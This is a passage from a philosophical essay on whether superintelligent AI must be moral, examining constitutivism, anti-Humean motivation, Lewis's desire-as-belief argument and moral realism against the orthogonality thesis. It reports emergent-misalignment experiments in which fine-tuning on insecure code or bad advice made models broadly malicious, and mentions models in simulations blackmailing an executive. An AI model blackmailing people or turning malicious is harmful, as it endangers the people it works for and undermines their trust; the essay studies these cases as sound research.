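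Silverstein defends constitutivism without claiming that agency is inescapable. People escape it whenever they fall asleep, and some escape it permanently by suicide. He separates two versions of Enoch's question. An agent can sensibly ask whether to remain one, for instance when she considers a general anaesthetic or a third martini. The answer depends on agency's own norm, and it may be that she should stop being an agent for a while. The question makes no sense for a being that is not an agent, because such a being cannot act for reasons and so has none. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* likewise argues that the nature of agency could ground reasons for agents even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

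These replies may well save constitutivism as an account of where agents' reasons come from. They do so by conceding that shmagents are possible and have no reasons to be moral. That concession matters more for the orthogonality thesis than whether the shmagent can win the argument.

### Building a shmagent

Engineers might build something like Enoch's hypothetical shmagent. They could design a system that predicts, plans and pursues a goal without ever giving it the constitutive aim of agency, so they would not need to persuade it to give that aim up. A chess program already searches for good moves without evaluating whether it should play. Whether a system could plan across every domain without becoming an agent in Ferrero's sense is a harder question, and the answer depends on what designs can work.

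Ferrero and Silverstein give constitutivists a possible answer. They doubt that a shmagent, which lacks the constitutive features of agency, would behave much like an agent for long. Silverstein compares the idea of a shmagent to that of a game just like chess except that it has no pieces, no board and different rules. He suspects that a shmagent would at best resemble what Harry Frankfurt called a wanton, a creature that acts on its desires without ever reflecting on which of them to act on.

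A wanton with a single stable desire and superhuman foresight could still be very dangerous. The comparison with chess is persuasive only if planning depends on the missing feature. If that feature is a concern for self-constitution, or a readiness to treat other people's reasons as one's own, engineers may be able to leave it out and keep the planning. Ferrero's parrot would then be a poor comparison, because a parrot's words match a philosopher's by coincidence, while the machine would arrive at a good planner's moves by working out their consequences.

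A constitutivist can respond by denying that such a machine is an agent. The machine would then have no reasons and would do nothing wrong, and people would have to treat it more like a flood than a murderer. This answer is consistent and does not affect constitutivism about human agents. But it does not make the machine any less capable, and the orthogonality thesis remains true of machines with goals even if philosophers decline to call them agents.

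Alternatively, the constitutivist can define agency broadly enough to cover every system that plans for a goal. The machine is then subject to the norms of agency, but those norms seem to require little more than accurate beliefs and effective means, which the machine already has. Probably no definition of agency both includes the machine and brings morality with it. To avoid this dilemma, constitutivists need to derive a moral norm from planning itself and show that no good planner could violate it.

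A machine that began as a full agent might also have a motive to stop being one. If it expected reflection to turn it away from paperclips, it could build an unreflective successor and shut itself down. Silverstein points out that an agent can stop being an agent by performing one last action. He would add that the norms of agency still apply to that action, but the machine could perform it anyway.

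### Constructivism with and without moral content

In a blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), the philosopher John Danaher criticises Bostrom from a position close to the thin version of constitutivism. Danaher calls himself a constructivist, meaning that he thinks moral facts are built from the basic elements of practical or instrumental rationality. If he were right, Bostrom could not protect his thesis by setting aside richer notions of rationality, because morality would already follow from the means-end reasoning skill that Bostrom counts as intelligence.

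In the post, though, Danaher concentrates on what he sees as gaps in Bostrom's defence of the thesis and doesn't try to derive a moral norm. He thinks Bostrom replies to objections instead of giving a formal argument. Bostrom suggests that an overwhelming desire might cancel out whatever motivation moral beliefs bring. Danaher answers that a moral belief would seem to provide a decisive reason, so its motivating force should be very strong.

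Danaher objects mainly to Bostrom's treatment of Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom says the man might be irrational but could still be intelligent. Danaher calls this "a dubious definitional game" because he suspects that anyone very good at prediction and planning could not sustain such indifference. His suspicion is plausible for Parfit's original character, who disrupts his own plans, but less so for a stable version such as Street's Indy. Even if good planning did rule out Tuesday indifference, it would require only that an agent's concerns fit together over time, and a paperclip maximiser's concerns do.

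Danaher also argues that disproving the orthogonality thesis would not by itself show that machines are safe. Bostrom's warning depends on a separate claim, that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. Pursuing some of these may harm people even if the final goal is benign.

Sharon Street, a Humean constructivist, accepts that some norms come with valuing but derives no moral content from them. On her view, a consideration is a reason for an agent if the judgment that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other evaluative judgments. Some norms are constitutive of making such judgments. For example, a person might say he has a conclusive reason to reach the summit and fully see that he must start climbing to get there, yet think he has no reason at all to climb. If so, he is not really judging that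 he has a reason to reach the summit.

Norms of this kind require an agent's values to fit together, but don't specify what the agent should value. The content comes from the values an agent happens to start with, which is why Street can allow for her coherent Caligula. If the paperclip maximiser makes evaluative judgments at all, its judgment that it has reason to get steel survives this scrutiny, so Street's view implies that it really has a reason to melt down the hospital.

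## Anti-Humeanism, on which some beliefs motivate by themselves

Smith's puzzle also disappears if the Humean theory of motivation is false. Anti-Humeans think that some beliefs, including moral ones, can motivate people without help from an independent desire. Smith's judgment that he ought to give to famine relief can then be a belief that necessarily motivates him, whether or not he already wanted the hungry to eat. The derivation of the contradiction fails at its third line or, if the belief brings a desire with it, at its fifth, so cognitivism and motivational internalism can both be true without revision.

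Anti-Humeanism threatens the orthogonality thesis more than expressivism or externalism does. The third step of the intelligence-to-morality argument goes from moral knowledge to motivation, and anti-Humeans give up the standard reason for rejecting it. On their view, if there are moral truths and a paperclip maximiser learned that melting down a hospital is wrong, that knowledge alone could motivate it to stop. The argument would still depend on its second step, that enough intelligence guarantees such knowledge, and its fourth, that the new motive overrides the desire for paperclips.

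### Three ways a belief might motivate

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepts that anyone who acts intentionally has a desire to do what he does, but he thinks Humeans draw too much from this. Some desires, such as hunger, simply arise, while others result from reasoning, as when someone who finds nothing appetising in the refrigerator comes to want to go shopping. This reasoning starts from hunger, but Nagel denies that reasoning must always start from a desire to produce a new one. Suppose a woman believes that she will have a toothache next year unless she sees a dentist now. Nagel would say that her future pain gives her a reason to go now, and that recognising this reason can produce the desire to go. He extends the account to altruism, holding that someone who sees herself as one person among others who are equally real can recognise their pain as a reason for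 her to act.

A Humean will reply that the woman already had a general desire for her own future comfort. Nagel can agree and still say that she has this desire *because* her future interests move her. Both accounts predict that she will call the dentist, so ordinary cases of prudence don't settle the dispute. An agent that starts without that desire would be a better test. On Nagel's account it could acquire the desire from its beliefs, but Sinhababu's stronger Humean theory rules this out.

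McDowell, replying to Foot, argued that seeing a situation correctly can itself move a person. A kind woman who notices that another guest is shy and sensitive sees that he needs gentle handling, and she needs no further desire in order to act. Someone who isn't moved at all doesn't fully share her view of the situation. We can still say she wants to spare the guest embarrassment, but McDowell thinks we say this because of how she sees him.

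Other anti-Humeans propose that a moral judgment is a single state that is both a belief and a desire. J. E. J. Altham named such states "besires" in 1986. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world and the world is supposed to fit desires, but one state could play both roles because the roles can concern different things. Smith's besire would be a belief that giving is right and a desire to give. It would go away, as a belief should, if he learned that the charity was a fraud. If he noticed only that he had not given yet, it would remain and lead him to find his wallet, as a desire should.

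It is harder for defenders of besires to explain why a state could not play the role of a belief without also playing the role of a desire. A depressed person may seem as sure as ever that she ought to help, yet feel no pull to do it. An engineer might similarly build a machine with a state that responds to moral arguments exactly as Smith's does but has no effect on what the machine wants. A defender of besires can deny that this state is a moral judgment, but, as with Tresan's Tuesday beliefs, that relabels the state without changing what the machine does.

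### Lewis's argument against treating desire as belief

David Lewis argued in 1988 that one precise form of anti-Humeanism, which he called the desire-as-belief thesis, contradicts the standard theory of rational belief and choice. The thesis requires a rational agent to desire a thing exactly to the extent that she believes it to be good (Hájek and Pettit 2004, *Desire Beyond Belief*). Lewis intended it to cover besires, states that are "at once beliefs and desires", because he treated talk of them as equivalent to talk of beliefs necessarily connected to desires.

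The argument uses two measures. An agent's credence in a proposition A, written C(A), is how probable she thinks it is, from 0 to 1. Its desirability, V(A), is how much she wants it to be true, on the same scale. V(A) is an average of the values of the different ways in which A could be true, each weighted by how probable it is if A is true. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, give a short version of the argument:

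1. By the desire-as-belief thesis, V(A) = C(A is good). This holds both before and after the agent learns something.
2. Learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. It rules out only possibilities in which A is false, and these never counted towards the average.
3. After the agent learns A, her credence that A is good becomes C(A is good, given A). By line 1, V(A) now equals that.
4. So C(A is good, given A) = C(A is good). In other words, A and "A is good" must be probabilistically independent.
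5. Line 1 applies to every rational agent, so this independence must hold under every credence function.

The last line is impossible to satisfy, because learning something can destroy independence. Suppose A is the proposition that a hospital stays open. An agent has a credence of 0.5 that it will and a credence of 0.4 that its staying open would be good, and she treats the two as independent. Then she learns only that at least one of the two is true. This rules out the possibility that neither is true, and she rescales her credences in the other three possibilities so that they add up to 1.

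| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Stays open, and that is good | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Stays open, and that is not good | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Closes, though staying open would be good | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Closes, and staying open would not be good | 0.30 | 0 |

Her credence that it would be good for the hospital to stay open is now 0.4 divided by 0.7, or about 0.57. But if she supposes that it stays open, her credence that this is good is still 0.4, because the new information ruled out only possibilities in which it closes. The desire-as-belief thesis therefore requires her to want the hospital to stay open to degree 0.57 and also to degree 0.4.

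Hájek and Pettit point out that it doesn't help to say desire only roughly matches belief, because the gap can be very large. If the agent had started with credences of 0.01 and 0.1, learning the same thing would have raised her credence that staying open is good to about 0.92, but her credence in this given that it stays open would still be 0.1.

Lewis presented his argument as a defence of the Humean theory against only one sort of opponent, and it doesn't prove the theory. It relies on uncertainty about what is good, because someone certain that A is good is equally certain of it on the supposition that A is true. Nagel and McDowell write about people who simply judge that they have a reason or see what a situation requires. Neither holds that the strength of every desire equals the person's credence that its object is good.

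### Replies to Lewis

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's calculation but point out that it keeps the proposition "A is good" fixed while the agent's credences change. On some theories of ethics, the meaning of "good" depends on the agent's state of mind. G. E. Moore described a subjectivist theory on which a person who calls something good is reporting that she approves of it. If her attitudes change when she learns something, the proposition she expresses may change too, so her desire may still match her belief. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it "too easy", since "good" would no longer mean objectively good.

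A paperclip maximiser could accept this subjectivist form of anti-Humeanism without changing its behaviour. By calling an outcome good, it would mean that it favoured that outcome, and it favours outcomes with more paperclips. Hájek and Pettit's treatment of "right" could change its behaviour. Many consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that promises the most good according to the agent's own probabilities. The meaning of "right" then varies with those probabilities, which is enough to block Lewis's proof, but what counts as good can be the same for everyone, such as the happiness of all sentient beings. A consequentialist of this kind could add that believing an act right brings a desire to do it. A maximiser that came to believe that sparing the hospital was right in this sense would then want to spare it.

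Bradley and List object to a different part of Lewis's argument. They divide propositions into evaluative ones, about what is good or what anyone ought to do, and non-evaluative ones, about matters such as how many patients a hospital has. An agent can treat the two kinds as independent, so that her credence in any combined state of the world is her credence in its non-evaluative part multiplied by her credence in its evaluative part. Learning a purely non-evaluative fact then never changes her credences about what is good. The desire-as-belief thesis is consistent for such an agent, provided that it covers only desires about non-evaluative matters and that she learns only non-evaluative facts.

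The information in the hospital example is neither purely factual nor purely evaluative, because it links a fact about the hospital to a claim about value. Bradley and List think that after learning such information, an agent *should* change how much she wants A when she learns that A is true. That seems right about the example. Once she knows that at least one of the two claims is true, learning that the hospital stays open explains why, so the claim that its staying open is good loses the support it had gained. Her desire would naturally fall from 0.57 to 0.4.

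Bradley and List conclude that three claims cannot all be true: the desire for A always equals the belief that A is good, learning A never changes the desire for A, and A is sometimes correlated with its own goodness. Humeans reject the first, but an anti-Humean can reject the second or the third instead. *Desire Expectation Invariance* also argues that the second claim is false. Lewis would answer that the second claim follows from calculating desirability as an average. But the calculation assumes that learning something never changes the value of each fully described possibility, and Bradley and List dispute this assumption.

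Another option is to change the thesis. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, suggests that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its *expected goodness*, which is the probability-weighted average of how good it might be, rather than the probability that it is good. He shows that this is consistent with decision theory and thinks that both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept it. If both can accept it, it does not show whether beliefs about goodness produce desires or merely match them.

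*David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* proposes two further replies to Lewis. Anti-Humeans could adopt a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would cause, or they could say that Lewis has refuted the thesis only for hyper-idealised agents and not for ordinary people. The second reply offers little support for the hope that intelligence will make machines moral, because a superintelligence would presumably be closer to the ideal than people are.

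Lewis's argument therefore gives the orthogonality thesis only limited support. It counts against a simple and general equation of desire with belief, but a moral belief could still motivate a machine in several ways.

### Bostrom's three reasons

Bostrom gives three reasons why the orthogonality thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false. First, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motive that its beliefs produce. This answers Nagel and the defenders of besires, as long as they allow that stronger desires can outweigh a moral motive. For example, the maximiser could want to spare the patients because it judges that it ought to, but want the steel more.

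Appealing to overriding desires does not answer the desire-as-belief thesis. If every desire is exactly as strong as the belief that its object is good, an agent cannot have a powerful desire for paperclips that its beliefs do not support. A paperclip maximiser would have to be confident that paperclips are good, which leaves the question of whether greater intelligence would correct that belief. The appeal also fails against McDowell, who thinks that seeing clearly what virtue requires silences contrary considerations rather than outweighing them. On his view, a strong desire for paperclips could keep the machine from seeing the situation clearly, but could not override what virtue requires once the machine saw it clearly.

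Bostrom's second reason is that even an agent with unlimited intelligence might lack the beliefs that motivate by themselves. This is the better reply to McDowell, because the machine can predict what a kind person would notice about the shy guest, how she would describe him and what she would do next, without sharing the view of him that moves her. The reply also works against besires. If a moral judgment has a desire built into it, anti-Humeans still have to show why skill at prediction and planning should produce that desire.

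Bostrom's reply is less effective against Nagel, because Nagel's account starts from fairly ordinary beliefs. A superintelligence will know that the patients are real, that they can suffer and that it is only one agent among many. Bostrom would have to say that the machine can know all this without ever concluding that their suffering gives it a reason to act. I find this plausible for the maximiser.

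Nagel's altruist treats her own future pain as a reason to act, and then finds no basis for treating other people's pain differently. The paperclip maximiser does not treat its own interests as reasons. It would melt down its own parts to make paperclips, so it has no partiality towards itself to correct.

Bostrom's third reason is that engineers might build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. If only beliefs can motivate in the way anti-Humeans describe, none of their theories would apply to such a system. This reason covers every form of anti-Humeanism, but it is the most speculative. A system that predicts and plans needs something that keeps track of the world and guides what it does. Many philosophers would call that a belief, so the reason works only if a motivating belief has to be something more.

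To defeat all three reasons, an anti-Humean would have to show that any sufficiently good planner must have the relevant moral belief or an equivalent state, that this state motivates any mind that has it, and that the motivation is strong enough to override all others. Neither Nagel's account of reasons, McDowell's account of perception, nor the idea of a besire establishes all three claims.

### Whether machines learn knowledge and values together

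Bostrom's reasons concern minds that could exist. Language models learn most of what they know by predicting human writing, which is full of value judgments, so they might acquire knowledge and values together. Developers do not build them like the agent that writers on AI risk often imagine, whose builders choose its goal freely and add that goal to a general ability to plan.

In 2020, Peter Railton generalised this idea, hypothesising that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethically relevant features have a common basis. Dung reports that Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths among his evidence and does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Dung therefore considers the hypothesis strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but contrary to its spirit because it would make an immoral superintelligence unlikely. An anti-Humean may also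 reject Dung's distinction between moral reasoning and moral motivation, because she thinks some ways of recognising an ethical feature already involve caring.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes the stronger claim that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models at all. He gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is", which it will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong", because that is how people write. The model selects plausible words, and what people find plausible depends on their values as well as their knowledge. Heylighen concludes that a model asked to design a system for maximising paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

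Heylighen adds an argument meant to apply to any intelligence. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would face roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. Even with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>2000</sup> possible 500-word answers to a question. No agent can examine every option and then apply its goal to the results, so it needs values to determine from the start what is relevant. He thinks that an agent with a single rigid goal would lack this guidance and could not cope with the real world.

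The chess example seems to count against his conclusion. Chess programs defeat the best human players without examining every sequence of moves, because they estimate which positions are promising. Those estimates are values in a sense, but they concern only winning. A paperclip maximiser would likewise need a detailed sense of what is relevant to making paperclips, including which suppliers are reliable and which people might interfere, but it doesn't follow that it would need to care about those people. Heylighen concedes that a model trying to help its user might look for material to blackmail the user's boss unless developers add safeguards. Some models in Anthropic's simulations did something similar when they blackmailed an executive.

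### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on emergent misalignment test more directly how a model's values are connected. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned models that developers had already trained to behave well, which means they trained them further on a smaller set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the examples as 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. Afterwards the models gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or insecure code requested for educational purposes.

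The educational control separates the effect of the code from the effect of its apparent purpose. Either set of examples could teach a model to write vulnerable code, but only the set in which an assistant gave such code to an unsuspecting user made the model malicious elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They then asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the areas produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice told someone who needed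 money quickly to rob a bank and start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly greater effect than obviously wrong advice.

The size of the effect varies a good deal. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the language model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning, and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice. But *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or enthusiasm for extreme sports, mixed with ordinary conversations, and only one became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%, give or take 8 points.

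These results partly resemble what we would expect if Railton's hypothesis were true. Training a model to give false answers about cars also makes its moral answers worse, as though accuracy and decency had a common source. But a model usually needs some grasp of the right advice to give subtly wrong advice, so it may have learned to mislead people without losing any knowledge. To test Railton's claim, researchers would need to check whether the malicious model had also become worse at solving problems when it tried. Wang and colleagues discarded incoherent answers, so their results show that the model could be both malicious and coherent, but coherence is a low standard for intelligence.

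Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, and compared them before and after fine-tuning. Ten features had an especially strong influence on misalignment. One of them, called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Training a model on just 200 good examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

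In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers in well-behaved models to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A model therefore learns from human writing how bad characters think as well as what decent people approve of, and in learning to predict a villain's words it also learns to produce them.

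Good values can also spread beyond the areas covered in training. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of the small model Mistral-7B that would help with almost anything and gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of a set of harmful requests. They fine-tuned copies of it on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safe responses to a single kind of request, either harassment or illegal acts. Separate copies learned from responses written to fit a consequentialist, Kantian or virtue-based set of principles, or one that made the AI subordinate to humans. All the copies became safer in areas the training had not covered, and even the least successful gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original.

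The copies also picked up some of the ethical theory behind their examples. For instance, those trained on consequentialist responses agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about strict duties. Agreeing with a statement is weak evidence of motivation, but the change in how the copies handled harmful requests shows that the training affected more than their opinions.

### Entanglement in some systems and impossibility in all

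The experiments show that a language model's values are connected to one another, and probably to its knowledge of the characters in its training text. Training a model to cut corners in one kind of work may therefore change its behavior everywhere. Good behavior trained in a narrow area may also spread further than expected.

But the orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. Dung sets a useful standard for refuting it: one must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. None of the experiments shows this. If anything, they slightly support the thesis, since a few thousand examples, or a change to a single feature, can make a well-behaved model malicious while it still answers coherently. The original Mistral model could follow instructions and had almost no tendency to refuse harmful ones.

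These findings do not show that the thesis is true either. The malicious models were far from superintelligent, and none had a stable final goal like making paperclips. Railton might be right that damage to moral sensitivity harms systems more as they become more capable. If so, developers who rely on learning from human writing may find it difficult to build a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser. They might still build one by another method. An obstacle to every method would have to come from the nature of intelligence rather than from current training methods.

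## Moral realism with strong internalism, and the argument that a superintelligence must be moral

If there are moral truths, enough intelligence always finds them, and finding them always moves an agent decisively, then nobody could build a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. The machine would stop melting down a hospital for its steel once it discovered that doing so was wrong. This position contradicts the orthogonality thesis more directly than any other in metaethics, because it supports all four steps of the intelligence-to-morality argument.

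The argument that a superintelligence must be moral requires moral realism and a form of internalism on which moral knowledge overrides every other motive. Ordinary motivational internalism is too weak, because it guarantees only some motivation.

### Häggström's "Tall Order"

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, defends the orthogonality thesis but has also described what would defeat it. His paper *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) examines moral realism as one of four challenges to a theory that combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. He judges the challenges "far from conclusive" but recommends some caution about predictions based on the theory.

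In his 2021 reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström draws on the earlier paper to list three conditions under which a superintelligence would have to be moral. He calls them together the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

1. Moral realism: there is an objectively true morality.
2. Moral cognitivism: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. Moral internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is must act in accordance with it.

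The last two conditions are stronger than their names suggest. Cognitivism usually means only that moral judgments are beliefs, which an error theorist can accept while denying that anyone could learn a moral truth. Häggström's version adds that moral truths can be learned, but even this may be too weak for the argument, since a machine that can learn them might never try. His internalism covers both the third and fourth steps of the intelligence-to-morality argument, because it requires agents to act on the moral truths they know, not merely to feel some motivation to do so.

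Häggström uses the example of a machine whose only goal is to win at Go to show why the third condition matters. Suppose the true morality consists of the Ten Commandments. The machine could work out that killing all humans would violate the commandments more times than letting them live. It could still kill everyone, because its goal is to win at Go, not to follow the commandments, and killing everyone improves its chances of winning.

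He is sceptical about the Tall Order, and remarks on how benign a universe it describes. The laws of nature would permit intelligent arrangements of matter and also guarantee that every sufficiently intelligent one worked for the good. But someone who thinks that understanding a moral truth necessarily includes being moved by it would not see this as a lucky accident, because on that view the guarantee doesn't have to come from the laws of nature.

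### A circular defence of the thesis

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser could not realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals in this way would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do.

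He later conceded that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it". It assumes that a stable final goal of making paperclips is possible, which the Tall Order would rule out. The answer also doesn't help an engineer tell which kind of machine she has built, since the two would behave identically until one made its moral discovery.

His main argument, which resembles Dung's, is that the machine would keep its goal because switching would almost always lead to fewer paperclips. This argument has the same problem, because if moral knowledge can itself change what an agent wants, the machine may stop comparing goals by how many paperclips they would lead to.

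Häggström describes one case in which the maximiser would change its goal by its own standard. A more powerful machine reads the maximiser's source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the other machine will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the other machine will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Obeying results in more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. This needs no moral insight, so it does not support the Tall Order, but it shows that a very intelligent agent need not keep its final goal forever.

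Following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, Häggström also describes possibilities between the two extremes. According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence that revised its goals could end up with almost any goal, whereas according to the Tall Order it could end up only with the one that morality prescribes. There might instead be a moderate number of goals it could end up with. Developers would then have to give it a starting goal from which it would drift towards a good one.

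### Whether moral realism is enough

Some writers claim that moral realism by itself defeats the thesis, or nearly does. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a 2023 forum post by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, starts from Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. If he were fully rational, the post argues, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. The argument then moves from this man to machines:

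1. Some things, such as pleasure, are objectively worth pursuing, and paperclips are not.
2. A superintelligence would be good at reasoning in general, so it would find this out.
3. A fully rational agent pursues what it knows to be worth pursuing.
4. So a superintelligence would pursue pleasure and not paperclips.

The conclusion follows only if a superintelligence is fully rational, and the third line is a form of conditional internalism. A Humean about motivation will object that a machine with no prior desire for pleasure would not acquire one by learning that pleasure is good. Bentham's Bulldog returns to the Tuesday example and replies that full rationality would remove the machine's indifference, just as it would remove the man's. This reply assumes that full rationality involves more than coherence, which Sharon Street denies. A moral realist could agree with Street about rationality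 and still think the maximiser acts wrongly.

The post also replies to Bostrom's suggestion that an overriding desire could keep a machine pursuing its goal whatever it believed. It argues that people have overcome instincts such as disgust by reflecting on them, so a machine that had experienced pleasure might overcome its desire to make paperclips. But people who overcome disgust this way usually have other concerns that conflict with it, such as fairness to those it harms, while the maximiser has no other final goal that could conflict with making paperclips.

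Bentham's Bulldog puts the probability of moral realism at 85%. The post then argues that if realism is false, nothing matters, so people lose nothing by assuming that it is true. It gives this wager a 50% chance of succeeding, counts only half of the remaining 15% against realism, and concludes that the probability of realism is 92.5%. This is a mistake, because a wager can give people a reason to act as if realism were true but cannot make it more likely to be true, and what a superintelligence would discover depends on whether it *is* true. After considering all the objections, the post puts the probability of the orthogonality thesis at about 50%.

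A later post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, argues against Armstrong's version of the thesis, on which high intelligence constrains an agent's possible final goals very little:

1. There are true facts about morality.
2. Greater intelligence tends to make an agent's beliefs true.
3. So it tends to make an agent's moral beliefs true.
4. Believing that something is morally wrong is a very good reason and motive not to do it.
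5. So a superintelligent agent will probably have final goals that fit its moral beliefs, which are probably true.
6. So superintelligent agents are likely to be moral.

Despite the title, the fourth line is not part of moral realism. According to a footnote, a strong externalist could reject it, and there are two ways to support it. The first is to claim that an *ideally* rational agent who judges something wrong has a decisive reason not to adopt it as a final goal. The second is to claim that the judgment gives any sufficiently rational agent some motivation, which other motives could outweigh. Many internalists would accept the second claim, but according to the footnote, it does not guarantee that even a perfectly rational agent would be moral. The first claim is strong enough for the argument, but it applies to a superintelligence only if intelligence brings ideal rationality.

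A commenter on the post pointed out that the argument also concerns what is likely. Several strong tendencies in a row can produce a weak result. If intelligence led to true moral beliefs in 80% of cases, those beliefs produced a motive in 80% of those cases, and the motive prevailed in 80% of those, only about half of superintelligent agents would be moral. The commenter added that a machine just clever enough to overpower humanity might be far below the level at which such tendencies become reliable. The post accepts that its argument does not refute Arbital's weak form of the thesis, that at least one possible design is a paperclip maximiser.

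### An agent without the faculty for moral knowledge

In reply, Bostrom grants moral realism and internalism for the sake of argument. He says the orthogonality thesis could still be true if an agent could have "impeccable instrumental rationality" while lacking some faculty needed to comprehend the moral facts fully. He adds that an agent could be superintelligent without being perfect at means-end reasoning in every domain.

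A person who has never seen colours can use an instrument that measures light to sort paints, and can learn to predict exactly which ones other people will call red, but she still lacks an understanding of colour that they have. Similarly, a machine might predict every moral verdict without the kind of understanding that would motivate it to act on them.

Bostrom's reply is conditional, because it works only if a machine can lack the moral faculty and still plan well. A critic can answer that this would be impossible for a large part of the range of intelligence and goals that the thesis is supposed to cover:

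1. Whoever understands the moral facts is motivated to act on them.
2. Human behaviour depends on the moral facts so closely that nobody can predict it well in new situations without understanding them.
3. An agent whose goal threatens people has to predict them well, because they will try hard to stop it.
4. So an agent with such a goal either understands morality and is moved by it, or predicts people badly and is likely to fail.

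If this is right, the orthogonality thesis would hold for goals that hardly affect anyone, such as counting grains of sand on an empty planet, but not for turning the world into paperclips. It could still hold for harmful goals if people didn't notice the threat until it was too late, or if the machine were so powerful that nothing they did could matter. A superintelligence might well become that powerful, but it would probably have to deal with people before then.

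The second line of argument is the weakest. To predict people, a machine needs to know what they believe about morality, whether or not they are right. Someone forecasting how many pilgrims will visit a shrine needs to know what the pilgrims think the saint can do, not whether the saint works miracles. A forecaster who relied on the moral truth would make worse predictions where people's moral beliefs are mistaken, as when men thought honour required them to fight duels.

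A realist could strengthen this argument by claiming that moral opinion slowly approaches the truth. The best way to predict which theorems mathematicians will prove in the next century may be to do the mathematics. If ethics is similar, the best way to predict people's moral views a century from now may be to work out which ones are true. A maximiser with long-term plans would then have a motive to do moral philosophy well. But it would have this motive only if it needed to predict moral opinion far into the future, and a machine might not need to do that to defeat the people alive now. The realist would also have to show that correctly predicting people's considered moral judgements amounts to the kind of moral understanding that motivates.

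### Whether moral ignorance reduces capability

The dispute therefore depends on whether an agent could lack moral knowledge without becoming less capable at anything else. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this unlikely. To take over the world, a machine would need to know calculus and what is possible and impossible, for instance that there can be no married bachelors. Nobody learns such facts simply by observing the world. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if the machine could discover them by reasoning, it could discover moral facts too.

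The post makes a similar point about creationists. We can imagine a being that reasons perfectly except that it rejects evolution, but we would not expect a superintelligence to be like that, since it would apply its general reasoning ability to biology too. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser may be easy to imagine without being a likely result of making a machine very intelligent.

However, Gibbard's contrast between arithmetical and moral mistakes also applies here. A machine that rejected evolution would fail to predict that bacteria become resistant to a drug, and that failure would be evidence of its mistake. But it is hard to name a prediction about steel or bacteria that would fail because the machine didn't recognize that melting down a hospital is wrong.

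The realist's best answer is that general abilities often produce knowledge that has no practical use. Humans evolved to survive and reproduce, yet they have proved theorems about prime numbers that helped with neither. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that moral knowledge arose the same way, as a by-product of general reasoning. A mind that could do all useful mathematics but no other kind would be very strange, because both kinds use the same methods of proof.

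This answer works for ethics only if moral reasoning uses the same methods as other reasoning. Much of it does, as when we check a principle for consistency or find a counterexample. But the maximiser would also need a premise about what is worth having for its own sake, and logic does not provide one. A realist may say that any competent mind simply sees that suffering is bad. She then seems to rely on a faculty like the one Bostrom says a machine could lack, and she still has to show that planning requires it.

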